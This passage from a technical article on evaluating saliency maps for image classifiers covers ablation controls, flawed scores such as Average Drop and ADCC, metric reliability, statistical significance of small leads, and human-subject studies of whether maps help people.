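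For some of these networks, the agreement follows from simple algebra. In a ResNet, the gradient at the final convolutional layer is the same in every cell of a grid, so multiplying each activation by its gradient and adding up the grids gives exactly the Grad-CAM map, before Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. Integrated Gradients starting from zero gives the same map, because the rest of the network is linear. VGG networks have several non-linear layers after the last convolution, so the agreement there is an empirical finding.

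Some differences remain. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation stayed noisy at VGG11's final layer, and RISE still placed its scores poorly for about half the grids. RISE used 1,000 masks, but a partial check with 6,000 gave similar results, so its low score probably isn't due to using too few masks. Grad-CAM++ also scored lower than Grad-CAM on these grids, where each tile contains a different class. This may be because Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients that help tell one class from another.

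The team then blurred the pixel-level maps to see how much of the remaining gap came from noise. With a wide blur, Integrated Gradients computed at the pixels outscored Grad-CAM at the final layer on VGG11. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same images. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's localisation scores and Grad-CAM's, without a blur and with the blur that raised it most.

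| Method | Network | No blur | Best blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Smoothness explained much of the apparent difference between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, but not the difference between gradient times input and Grad-CAM on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which recentres the activations around zero and so scrambles the signs that gradient times input depends on. ResNet18 has this step and their VGG11 did not, but the two networks differ in many other ways, so they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation. Blurring no longer helped there either. This test supports their explanation far better than the comparison between VGG11 and ResNet18 could, because it changed only that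 one component.

Blurring a finished map needs no extra model runs, whereas SmoothGrad, applied to the same two methods, needed 15 noisy copies of each image. Even with SmoothGrad at the best noise level found between 1% and 30%, the blur localised better in every case except gradient times input on ResNet18. An author whose method averages many runs should therefore compare it with a blur, which may provide most of the benefit with almost no extra computation. On DiFull, however, the blur spreads some importance across the tile borders into regions that cannot affect the score.

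The later paper runs a similar ablation on negative values. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a setting, γ, that adds weight to positive contributions as it works back through the network. Positive and negative contributions count equally at γ = 0, and negative ones count for less as γ grows. Rao and colleagues found that LRP localised poorly when γ was 0.01 or lower, especially at the pixels, but well at higher values, including the commonly used 0.25. They explain that suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs from the final layer, where most methods localise well anyway. LRP's high score may therefore come largely from the final layer, and its maps leave out part of what the network computed.

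### What a results table should contain

To show which part of a new method works, a results table needs rows for the method without its new part and for an older method with that part added, since a useful idea will often help more than one method. It should also include a random map and the simplest competing method, such as gradient times input with a blur. Every method should get the same amount of computation. If the new method runs the network 500 times per image, Integrated Gradients should get 500 steps and SmoothGrad 500 noisy copies.

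*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these controls. It proposes a method for VideoMamba, a video classifier that divides a clip into patches and processes them in order, adding information from each to a running state. The method splits the final state into the contributions of the individual patches. The paper compares its scores with those of two maps that ignore both the clip and the classifier, one marking the centre and one random. The table gives results for clips of people handling objects, except for the fourth row, which uses instructional videos. MambaLRP is a version of LRP for this kind of network.

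| Measure | Centre | Random | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point inside an object's box | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Overlap with the boxes | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Share of top cells that touch another top cell | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Top frame inside the annotated step | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
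| Insertion score minus deletion score, within frames | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The centre map ties with Integrated Gradients and beats Layer-CAM on the first measure. Its overlap with the boxes is only 0.01 below READ's. It also gets a perfect score on the third measure, which Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge is not evidence of faithfulness. Both controls score well below every real method only in the last row.

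In the fourth row, the random map does almost as well as Integrated Gradients and MambaLRP. The annotated steps cover about half of the frames, so a random map's expected score is about 0.50, and the 0.44 here was an unlucky draw. READ's 0.53 is therefore less impressive than the comparison with 0.44 suggests, although READ reached 0.59 and 0.58 on the smaller and larger versions of the classifier. Authors should average many random maps or calculate the expected score. The centre map's 0.07 is probably the result of a tie. The map is the same in every frame, so no frame ranks highest, and the software may choose the first.

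The team also tested two of READ's components, a new way of converting contributions to the state into contributions to the class score and a set of clean-up steps. On Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions, the within-frame score was 0.399 with neither, 0.426 with only the new conversion, 0.420 with only the clean-up and 0.433 with both. The combined gain of 0.034 is less than the sum of the separate gains, 0.048, so the two components' effects partly overlap. On the clips of people handling objects, the clean-up lowered the score for ranking whole frames from 0.174 to 0.154.

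One of READ's clean-up steps corrects for a convolution that mixes neighbouring patches before the classifier processes them. The step returns credit to the original patches using the convolution's own weights, which differ from channel to channel. When the team shuffled these weights between channels, the results on the object-handling clips were just as good. On those clips, the correction evidently helps because of the general shape of the weights, and matching each channel with its own weights adds nothing. Deleting the whole step would not have shown that this matching was unnecessary.

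Comparisons of computing time and memory also need to separate the method from its software. On the largest classifier, the published code for MambaLRP took 19.8 seconds per map and READ took 0.16 seconds, a 120-fold difference. The team rewrote MambaLRP with faster code and cut its time to 0.18 seconds, so almost all of that difference came from the software. READ's memory advantage is more substantial. A slightly slower version of READ peaked at 0.57 gigabytes, compared with 7.52 for the rewritten MambaLRP.

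### An ablation table, read line by line

Suppose a new method starts from gradient times input and adds two components. "Averaging" combines the maps from 20 slightly shifted copies of the image. "Agreement", the new idea, multiplies each region's importance by how closely the maps from two layers agree about it. The score in this table is how many percentage points the class probability falls when the 10% of the image ranked most important is blended into its surroundings. The numbers are invented.

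| Row | Map | Model runs | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random blobs | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Gradient times input | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | Gradient times input, blurred | 1 | 28 |
| 4 | Averaging only | 20 | 29 |
| 5 | Agreement only | 1 | 24 |
| 6 | Averaging and agreement (the full method) | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Full method, agreement values shuffled between regions | 20 | 29 |
| 8 | Blur and agreement | 1 | 32 |
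| 9 | Integrated Gradients, blurred | 20 | 29 |
| 10 | Grad-CAM | 1 | 30 |
| 11 | Grad-CAM and agreement | 1 | 33 |

Row 1 shows that removing any blob of this size causes an 8-point drop, so 8 is the baseline for the other scores. A paper that reported only rows 2 and 6 would show a 15-point gain and attribute it to agreement.

Averaging alone provides 11 of those points (row 4). A blur provides 10 of them with a single model run (row 3), so averaging is mostly a compute-heavy way to smooth the map.

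Agreement adds 6 points to the unsmoothed map (row 5) but only 4 to the smoothed map (row 6 versus row 4), probably because smoothing and agreement remove some of the same noise. Shuffling the agreement values between regions removes all 4 points (row 7), so the gain depends on giving each region its own value, not just on making the scores more uneven.

Row 8 scores within a point of the full method with a twentieth of the compute. In row 9, an established method is also given 20 runs and a blur, but the full method still leads by 4 points. Rows 10 and 11 show that adding agreement raises Grad-CAM's score by 3 points, enough to match the full method with one run instead of 20.

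The author should drop the averaging and present agreement as an addition to existing methods that raises scores on this test by 3 or 4 points once the maps are smooth.

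## Can the score itself be trusted, and is the difference real?

In the invented ablation table, a new component raises the score by 3 or 4 points. That gain matters only if a higher score means a better map and the gain would appear again on other images.

### A map that highlights everything

Average Drop, the measure that favoured Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM, is one of the scores listed in a recent review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026). The map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, darkens the low-scoring regions of the photograph. If y is the network's confidence in the class for the full photograph and o is its confidence for the darkened one, the drop for that image is

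100 × max(0, y − o) / y

A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 is a drop of 33%. The final score is the average drop over many images, and lower is better. A companion score, Average Increase, is the percentage of images for which confidence rises.

Neither formula penalises a map for highlighting too much. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left pixel. Multiplying a photograph by this map leaves it almost unchanged. They scored Fake-CAM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks. On VGG-16, its Average Drop was 0.15%, compared with 66.42% for Grad-CAM and 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best of the real methods.

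Fake-CAM also scored higher on Average Increase with VGG-16, at 45.51% to Score-CAM's 24.75%. Changing one corner pixel probably raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it, and this score counts every rise, however small. Score-CAM is ahead on Average Increase for ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 in Poppi and colleagues' own results, although they write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores for all six networks. Fake-CAM's useless map still came close on those two networks.

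The insertion test didn't fully expose Fake-CAM either. Fake-CAM came last on five of the six networks, but on VGG-16 it scored 35.70%, beating Grad-CAM's 19.56% and two other real methods. All but one of its pixels are tied, so its VGG-16 score depends on the order in which the software happens to restore them.

### A combined score and the map that fools it

Poppi and colleagues proposed combining Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights everything has a complexity of 1. Coherency checks whether the method gives the same map again when it receives the darkened photograph. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, with each measure written as a fraction:

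ADCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)]

A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is, so Fake-CAM's complexity gives it a very low score. But a map can avoid this penalty by highlighting everything halfway. Domeniconi and colleagues tested such a map, HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Those two pixels keep the rest of the map at 0.5 when the software rescales it. HalfCAM dims the photograph evenly, and a network can often still recognise the result.

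The table shows why this works. The first three rows are VGG-16 results from Poppi and colleagues. The last three apply the formula to uniform maps, using assumed drops. All figures are percentages.

| Map | Coherency | Complexity | Average Drop | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 69 | 16 | 66 | 54 |
| Score-CAM | 94 | 20 | 26 | 82 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 100 | 50 | 0 (assumed) | 75 |
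| 0.5 everywhere | 100 | 50 | 20 (assumed) | 71 |
| 0.3 everywhere | 100 | 30 | 10 (assumed) | 85 |

A fixed map gets perfect coherency because it never changes, so the combined score partly rewards maps that ignore the model. If dimming an image to 30% brightness lowered a network's confidence by only 10%, a blank grey map would outscore every real method that Poppi and colleagues tested.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks, and it scored about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. They therefore replaced Average Drop in the ADCC formula with ROAD, the removal test that blends missing pixels into their surroundings, and called the result ARCC. HalfCAM does badly on ARCC because it gives nearly all pixels the same importance, so removing the pixels it ranks highest has about the same effect as removing those it ranks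 lowest.

Published values of Average Drop are also hard to compare. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with o instead of y in the denominator, which would turn a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 into a drop of 200% instead of 67%. This is probably a misprint, since ADCC makes no sense with drops above 100%. *Abs-CAM* (Zeng, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses only the top 50% of each map's pixels as the mask and reports a drop of 41.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG16, far below the 66.42% above. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same safeguard of fixing the share of pixels for Grad-CAM++.

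### Grading the scores against known answers

A score that exposes three useless maps may still rank real methods badly. To check this, Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the networks could identify the class only from the shape. They were about 99% accurate.

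They made maps with ten methods on four networks and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each map matched the true shape. They then calculated how well each score, such as Average Drop or ROAD, correlated with that similarity. They repeated the test on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-drawn birds with removable parts, using the benchmark's own overall score as the standard. ARCC had the highest correlation on the shapes and was level with ROAD on the birds. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both.

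The result is strong evidence against Average Drop, which did worst by two different standards. The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker. Many of the shapes are small, and compact maps have higher cosine similarity to a small target. ARCC's complexity term also raises the scores of compact maps, so ARCC and cosine similarity will tend to agree whether or not the map reflects the network. This may be why ARCC's advantage disappeared on FunnyBirds.

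Unlike ROAD, ARCC also depends on the size of a map's scores. Raising every score in one map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75, left ROAD at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. But ARCC doesn't measure whether a region with twice the score has twice the effect. It mainly rates broader maps lower, which would be a mistake if the network really did use evidence from all over the image.

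Another control would be a fixed blob in the centre of the image, which did surprisingly well in localisation tests. Its coherency would be perfect. If its complexity were 0.1 and its ROAD score 0.3, its ARCC would be 0.55, higher than most of the averages the team reports for real methods on ImageNet. The ROAD score of 0.3 is a guess, and running the control would give the actual value.

### A new method judged by a new score

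Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC to evaluate RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several layers. When they applied RefineCAM to five existing methods on four networks, ARCC rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons and fell in the other seven, including four of the five on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer. On VGG11, DeepLIFT without refinement scored 0.54, higher than RefineCAM's best result of 0.49. So the paper's claim that RefineCAM "consistently outperforms existing methods" is too strong, even by its own measure.

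The team also used ARCC to choose how RefineCAM combines the layers. Multiplication scored higher than two kinds of averaging for four of the five methods. ARCC gives higher scores to compact maps, which multiplication produces, so the same bias influenced both the design and the evaluation.

Independent evidence would separate the two. The shapes dataset already allows a better test, since the team could compare RefineCAM's maps directly with the true shapes, without using ARCC. That test would still favour compact maps, so a useful second test would be FunnyBirds, which relies on the network's response to missing parts.

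### Scores with the same name for what they measure

Researchers rarely know the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) therefore borrows the distinction between validity and reliability from psychological testing. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. An unreliable test can't be valid, and researchers can check reliability without knowing the correct map.

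They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. One score, used by Samek and colleagues, was the average drop in output as pixels were removed in succession, starting with either the most or the least important. For the other, called "faithfulness", they changed one pixel at a time and correlated the resulting drops in output with the saliency map's values for those pixels. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

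To measure consistency, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and compared the rankings using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Identical rankings on every image give a value of 1, and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The results below are for removing 100 pixels, about a tenth of each image.

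| Score | Edge detector included, average colour | Edge detector excluded, average colour | Edge detector excluded, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important removed first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important removed first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No score came near 0.65. The highest value, 0.48, depended partly on including the edge detector, which consistently ranked low on that test. An author can therefore make a score look more reliable by adding a method that consistently does badly on it. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) avoids a similar problem by leaving out its random control when it calculates how well different scores agree.

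A difference in averages can be real even when alpha is low. One method can be better on average over 10,000 images and still be worse on 4,500 of them. But when alpha is low, the average can't be used to decide which map to trust for a particular image. Some of the inconsistency may also be genuine, because different methods may suit different images.

The reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found between the two removal orders is harder to explain away. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input or SHAP ranked first, depending on the replacement colour. When the least important were removed first, gradient times input ranked last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best. The edge detector, a control that uses no information about the network, therefore beat at least three of the four real methods. Its maps give low scores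 to flat areas of colour, and replacing those areas removes little that a classifier needs.

The methods with signed scores may also have done poorly because of a ceiling effect. Their lowest-ranked pixels are the ones they score as evidence against the class, so removing these should raise the class probability. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, these methods did better than random removal.

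Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores across images and concluded that they generally did not measure the same thing. For SHAP, the correlation between the two removal orders was 0.77. Because a large drop is good in one order and bad in the other, this strong positive correlation means that SHAP tends to do badly in one test on the same images where it does well in the other. The likely reason is that some images are fragile, so removing any pixels from them lowers the output, and both scores partly measure this fragility.

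### Testing the tests

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) shows that two scores for faithfulness can rank the same explanation methods differently. It compares the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on a small network trained on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. The gradient ranked first on one score and last on the other.

The MetaQuantus framework tests a score for two kinds of failure. A small change to the image or the model's weights that doesn't change the prediction should hardly affect the score, while a disruptive change should clearly affect it. Earlier sections applied the same two requirements to maps. MetaQuantus can help an author choose between versions of a score, such as versions with different replacement values, without knowing the correct map.

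A score can meet both requirements without being valid, as Hedström and colleagues accept. Suppose a score ignored the map and reported the network's confidence in its prediction. It would barely change after a harmless modification and change a lot after a disruptive one, but it would contain no information about the explanation.

Another approach is to change the classifier. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) builds on the work with Krippendorff's alpha and proposes changes to the network's training to make benchmark rankings more consistent. This could make comparisons between methods clearer, but the result may not carry over to a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

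In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 sources and found more than 400 automatic measures for explanations of all kinds, which they sorted into 41 groups. One group, which includes deletion and insertion, draws on 75 sources. They report that few measures come with a threshold for a good explanation, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to combine several measures into one.

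Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary measures, with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with naive or random controls. Deletion with black, deletion with grey and pixel flipping are similar measures, so good results on all three are much weaker evidence than good results on both deletion and a known-answer test.

### Training on the test

Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that a measure may stop being reliable once a method optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, propose a method, AHA, that is directly exposed to this problem because it trains a second network, the explainer, to produce maps with low deletion scores and high insertion scores.

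Ordinary training needs a score that changes smoothly, but deletion and insertion depend on the order of the pixels, which changes in jumps. AHA therefore replaces strict sorting with a soft version, where a region can be partly included among the most important. The team worried that the explainer might learn to exploit weaknesses in the classifier through patterns of individual pixels, so they rank larger regions during training and keep changing the size and position of the grid.

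They then added tests that AHA was not trained on, to show that its results were not artefacts of its training objective. The table compares the basic version of AHA with two other methods for vision transformers. MDA searches each image for the patch scores that do best on such tests, and TIS removes groups of patches and records the output. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | AHA | MDA | TIS |
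|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, 50,000 images, three replacement values | 0.473 | 0.456 | 0.496 |
| Insertion minus deletion, 5,000 high-confidence images, MDA's settings | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.565 |
| ROAD, same 5,000 images | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 |
| MAS, same 5,000 images | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.230 |
| Overlap with object outlines, another transformer | 0.667 | 0.702 | 0.586 |

On the 5,000 images, AHA led TIS by 0.151 on the measure it was trained for, but by only 0.012 on ROAD. The two scales aren't identical, but such a large difference between the leads suggests that much of AHA's advantage was specific to the measure it was trained for. TIS was ahead even on that measure when the evaluation used all 50,000 images and averaged over three replacement values.

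MDA beat AHA on MAS, which takes the size of the scores into account, and on overlap with the outlines. MAS is not an independent test of MDA, though, because some of the same people developed both and MDA also optimises the size of its scores. The overlap measures plausibility, so it doesn't show which method is more faithful.

In the paper's most independent test, Schinagl and colleagues planted a shortcut by retraining the classifier with a white circle in every training image of sunglasses. They kept the explainer they had trained for the original classifier. The explainer's first map of an image showed ordinary features of the class and missed the circle. After they adjusted the explainer to the new classifier for a few steps on that image, the map shifted towards the circle.

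So the basic version explains the classifier its explainer was trained on. It doesn't use the classifier's weights when it draws a map, so randomising them after training would leave the map for a given class unchanged. Anyone who updates the classifier has to retrain the explainer or use the slower version. Deletion and insertion scores for the original classifier would not have revealed this.

### A two-point lead on 300 images

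Even a valid score can mislead if the sample is too small. Suppose a new method hits the object in the pointing game on 198 of 300 images, or 66%, and an older one on 192, or 64%. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which a percentage varies from one random sample of images to another, is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 300) = 0.028, or about 2.8 points

If each method were tested on its own 300 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points, so a 2-point lead would be very weak evidence that one method is better.

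Both methods normally run on the same images, which allows a paired test. Images that both methods hit or both miss don't help to separate them, so the test uses only the images on which they differ. If the methods are equally good, each of those images is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The same lead of six images can then be convincing or worthless:

| Only the new method hits | Only the old method hits | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
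|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 36 | 30 | 0.54 |

Only the first result passes the usual threshold of 0.05. With 300 images, a lead of 1 point, or three images, can't pass it, because even a split of 3 to 0 has a probability of 0.25. If the methods differ on 22% of images, as in the last row, a lead of 2 points needs about 2,100 images to reach the threshold. The two accuracies alone don't show which row applies, so papers should also report the split.

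For scores such as deletion, researchers can subtract one method's score from the other's on each image and test whether the average difference is zero. Zeng and colleagues report an average deletion score of 0.1096 for their method and 0.1099 for Score-CAM over 5,500 images, without error bars. That difference of 0.0003 would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-image differences were below about 0.011, a tenth of the average score. Their lead on Average Increase, 30.1% to 29.7% on 500 images, is a difference of two images.

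Standard deviations in a results table can make a real difference look like noise. Domeniconi and colleagues report that RefineCAM raised the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18 from 0.37 ± 0.29 to 0.51 ± 0.31. The ± values describe how much scores vary between images, so the two ranges can overlap heavily even when the difference in means is real. With 1,000 images, the standard error of that difference is at most about 0.013 if the two sets of scores are not negatively correlated, so the gain is far too large to be chance. The gain for Layer-CAM on VGG11, from 0.28 to 0.29, could easily be due to chance.

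### More networks, more seeds, more chances to win

Testing on more images makes the result more precise for one network but doesn't show whether it holds for others. Poppi and colleagues used 50,000 images for each of their six networks, so sampling error was small. But Score-CAM led Grad-CAM by 28 points of ADCC on VGG-16 and trailed it by 2 on ResNeXt-101. Testing only VGG-16 would have given a precise result that didn't generalise. Testing several networks from one family also gives weaker evidence than testing the same number of networks with different designs.

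Random seeds are a separate source of variation. RISE draws random masks and SmoothGrad draws random noise, so their maps differ between runs on the same network. Averaging scores over many images removes most of this variation. When a method has to be trained, as AHA does, the author should train it several times from different random starts. Five runs scored on 1,000 images each give five observations of how training varies, not 5,000.

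Trying many scores also makes it easier to win by luck. Five scores, three replacement values and four networks give 60 comparisons. If two methods were equally good, about three of these would still pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. Holm's correction sets stricter thresholds for the smallest p-values. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20, only the first two pass, although four are below 0.05.

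Tuning needs similar care, because when many settings are tried on a few images, the best score is partly due to luck. *Playing the Network Backward* handles this well. It searched 2,021 configurations across all the methods on 50 validation images, then scored the chosen ones on 565 other images. It reports 95% intervals and paired tests with Holm's correction for three networks.

On the vision transformer, the new method placed 0.711 of its map inside the object outlines, compared with 0.644 for the best rival, and the difference was significant. On another localisation score, a version of the method led by 0.836 to 0.823, but that difference was not significant. The lead on ResNet-50 was only 0.719 to 0.711, but it was significant in the paired test. The paper also reused the transformer settings on a second collection of photographs, while searching for new settings for each rival, and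 the new method still placed the largest share of its map inside the outlines.

The same paper reports that older LRP methods did better than the new method on pixel flipping, even when the version of the new method was chosen for faithfulness. Its statistics therefore support a claim about localisation on these networks but count against a claim that the new method is more faithful.

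## Do people do a task better with the map?

A new method can beat other methods on every automatic score and still not help the person looking at the map. Testing whether it helps requires an experiment with people, but many such experiments only ask for opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from 1 to 5 on whether the map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the part of an artwork that showed, for example, the Virgin Mary, then ranked seven maps by how well they matched the marked area. Both designs measure plausibility, so a method could score well on either even if its maps didn't depend on the model.

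People can value explanations that don't help them much. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. But the participants had just done poorly on several tasks with those explanations, and when they saw their results, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 practitioners, 76% found explanation methods at least moderately helpful, while 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

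A better experiment gives people a question with a right answer and counts how often they get it right.

### Telling classes and networks apart

The Grad-CAM team ran two early experiments of this kind with online workers. In one, 43 workers saw maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and chose which kind each map was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. The team reported this as a 17-point improvement, but guessing would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM was only 11 points better than guessing.

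In the other experiment, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for photographs that both had classified correctly. On a scale where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable and −2 meant the opposite, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The workers picked the better network on average, but the experiment used only one pair of networks. VGG-16's maps might look tidier because of its design, not because it had learned more. This is a serious possibility because workers also preferred VGG-16 with Guided Backpropagation, which failed the weight test. A stronger experiment would use many pairs of networks, including different versions of the same design.

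The paper that introduced TCAV, the concept-based method from the planted-shortcut study, tested whether people could use saliency maps to answer a question with a known answer. The researchers trained networks on photographs with captions written across them, then removed the captions to see whether each network relied more on the picture or the text. Fifty online workers looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

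This is strong evidence that people can't reliably read such maps for this purpose, but the maps themselves may not be at fault. The workers had to compare faint scores spread over a large picture with bright scores on a small caption, and could easily have misjudged the totals. No group read TCAV scores, so the experiment also doesn't show that people would have done better with them.

Two papers use similar recognition tasks. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people had to work out which class a map was for in photographs containing at least two different objects. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reveals only the highlighted part of an image and asks people to name the class. It reveals no more of the image for rival methods than for its own, so they can't score higher by highlighting more. However, people may recognise a dog from its face even if the classifier relied on its collar. This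 task therefore measures how recognisable the highlighted region is to people, which is a form of plausibility.

### Catching the model's mistakes

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to decide whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Most people also saw one visual aid. For some, this was a control map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the network. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

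| Visual aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, none of the maps differed significantly from the others, and people who saw similar training images did significantly better than people who saw Grad-CAM maps. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbations or similar images did significantly worse than people who saw no visual aid.

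The label was wrong for two thirds of the images, and half of those contained tiny changes designed to fool the network. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dog breeds. People were evidently too willing to accept a breed name they couldn't check.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs with the usual mix of right and wrong labels. On ImageNet, the network alone was right 80.8% of the time, using a rule that accepted its label whenever its confidence passed a threshold. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps did 6 to 8 points better than the network alone. The researchers credit the heatmaps with about half of the largest gain. But one of those heatmaps is the control map, so much of this benefit may not come from what a map shows about the classifier.

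Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and decided whether they believed it. In another, they saw four maps of the same image, each for a different unnamed class, and chose the map for the true class. Some also chose the class they thought the model had predicted. These are the percentages for Grad-CAM:

| Participants' answer | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
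|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Found the true class (25 by chance) | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Found the model's prediction (25 by chance) | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Participants believed two thirds of the model's wrong predictions about birds. When the model was wrong, they identified the true class hardly more often than chance, but they identified the class the model had predicted more than half the time. The maps therefore contained some information about what the model had predicted, but not about whether it was right. A faithful map could produce this result, because a model that mistakes one bird for another may have strong evidence for the wrong one.

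### Predicting the model on new images

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps teach people how a model behaves. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a map for each. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps. They repeated the whole process twice with new examples. Leaving maps out of the test matters because a map could give away the answer. For example, a "map" that put a dot on the left for one class and on the right for the other would make prediction easy without explaining the model's behavior.

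The experiment used three classifiers. The first separated huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, the second separated two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and foxes, the model was wrong on half the images, so participants couldn't do well just by naming the animal. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed 723 after screening. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, with significant improvements in bold.

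| Map seen during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |

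Some of the best evidence that saliency maps can help comes from a test in which people predicted a biased classifier's output. They were right about 82% of the time with Grad-CAM maps, compared with 62% without maps. A control map gave no such benefit, so the gain didn't come simply from having something extra to look at.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the model's evidence is in the image but not what that evidence is. Someone who learns that the model relied on snow can predict what it will do with the next snowy picture, but learning that it relied on the ears isn't enough if both kinds of fox have ears in the same place. Their finding that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation. It is plausible, but with only three pairs of classes, other differences between the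 problems could also be responsible.

### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

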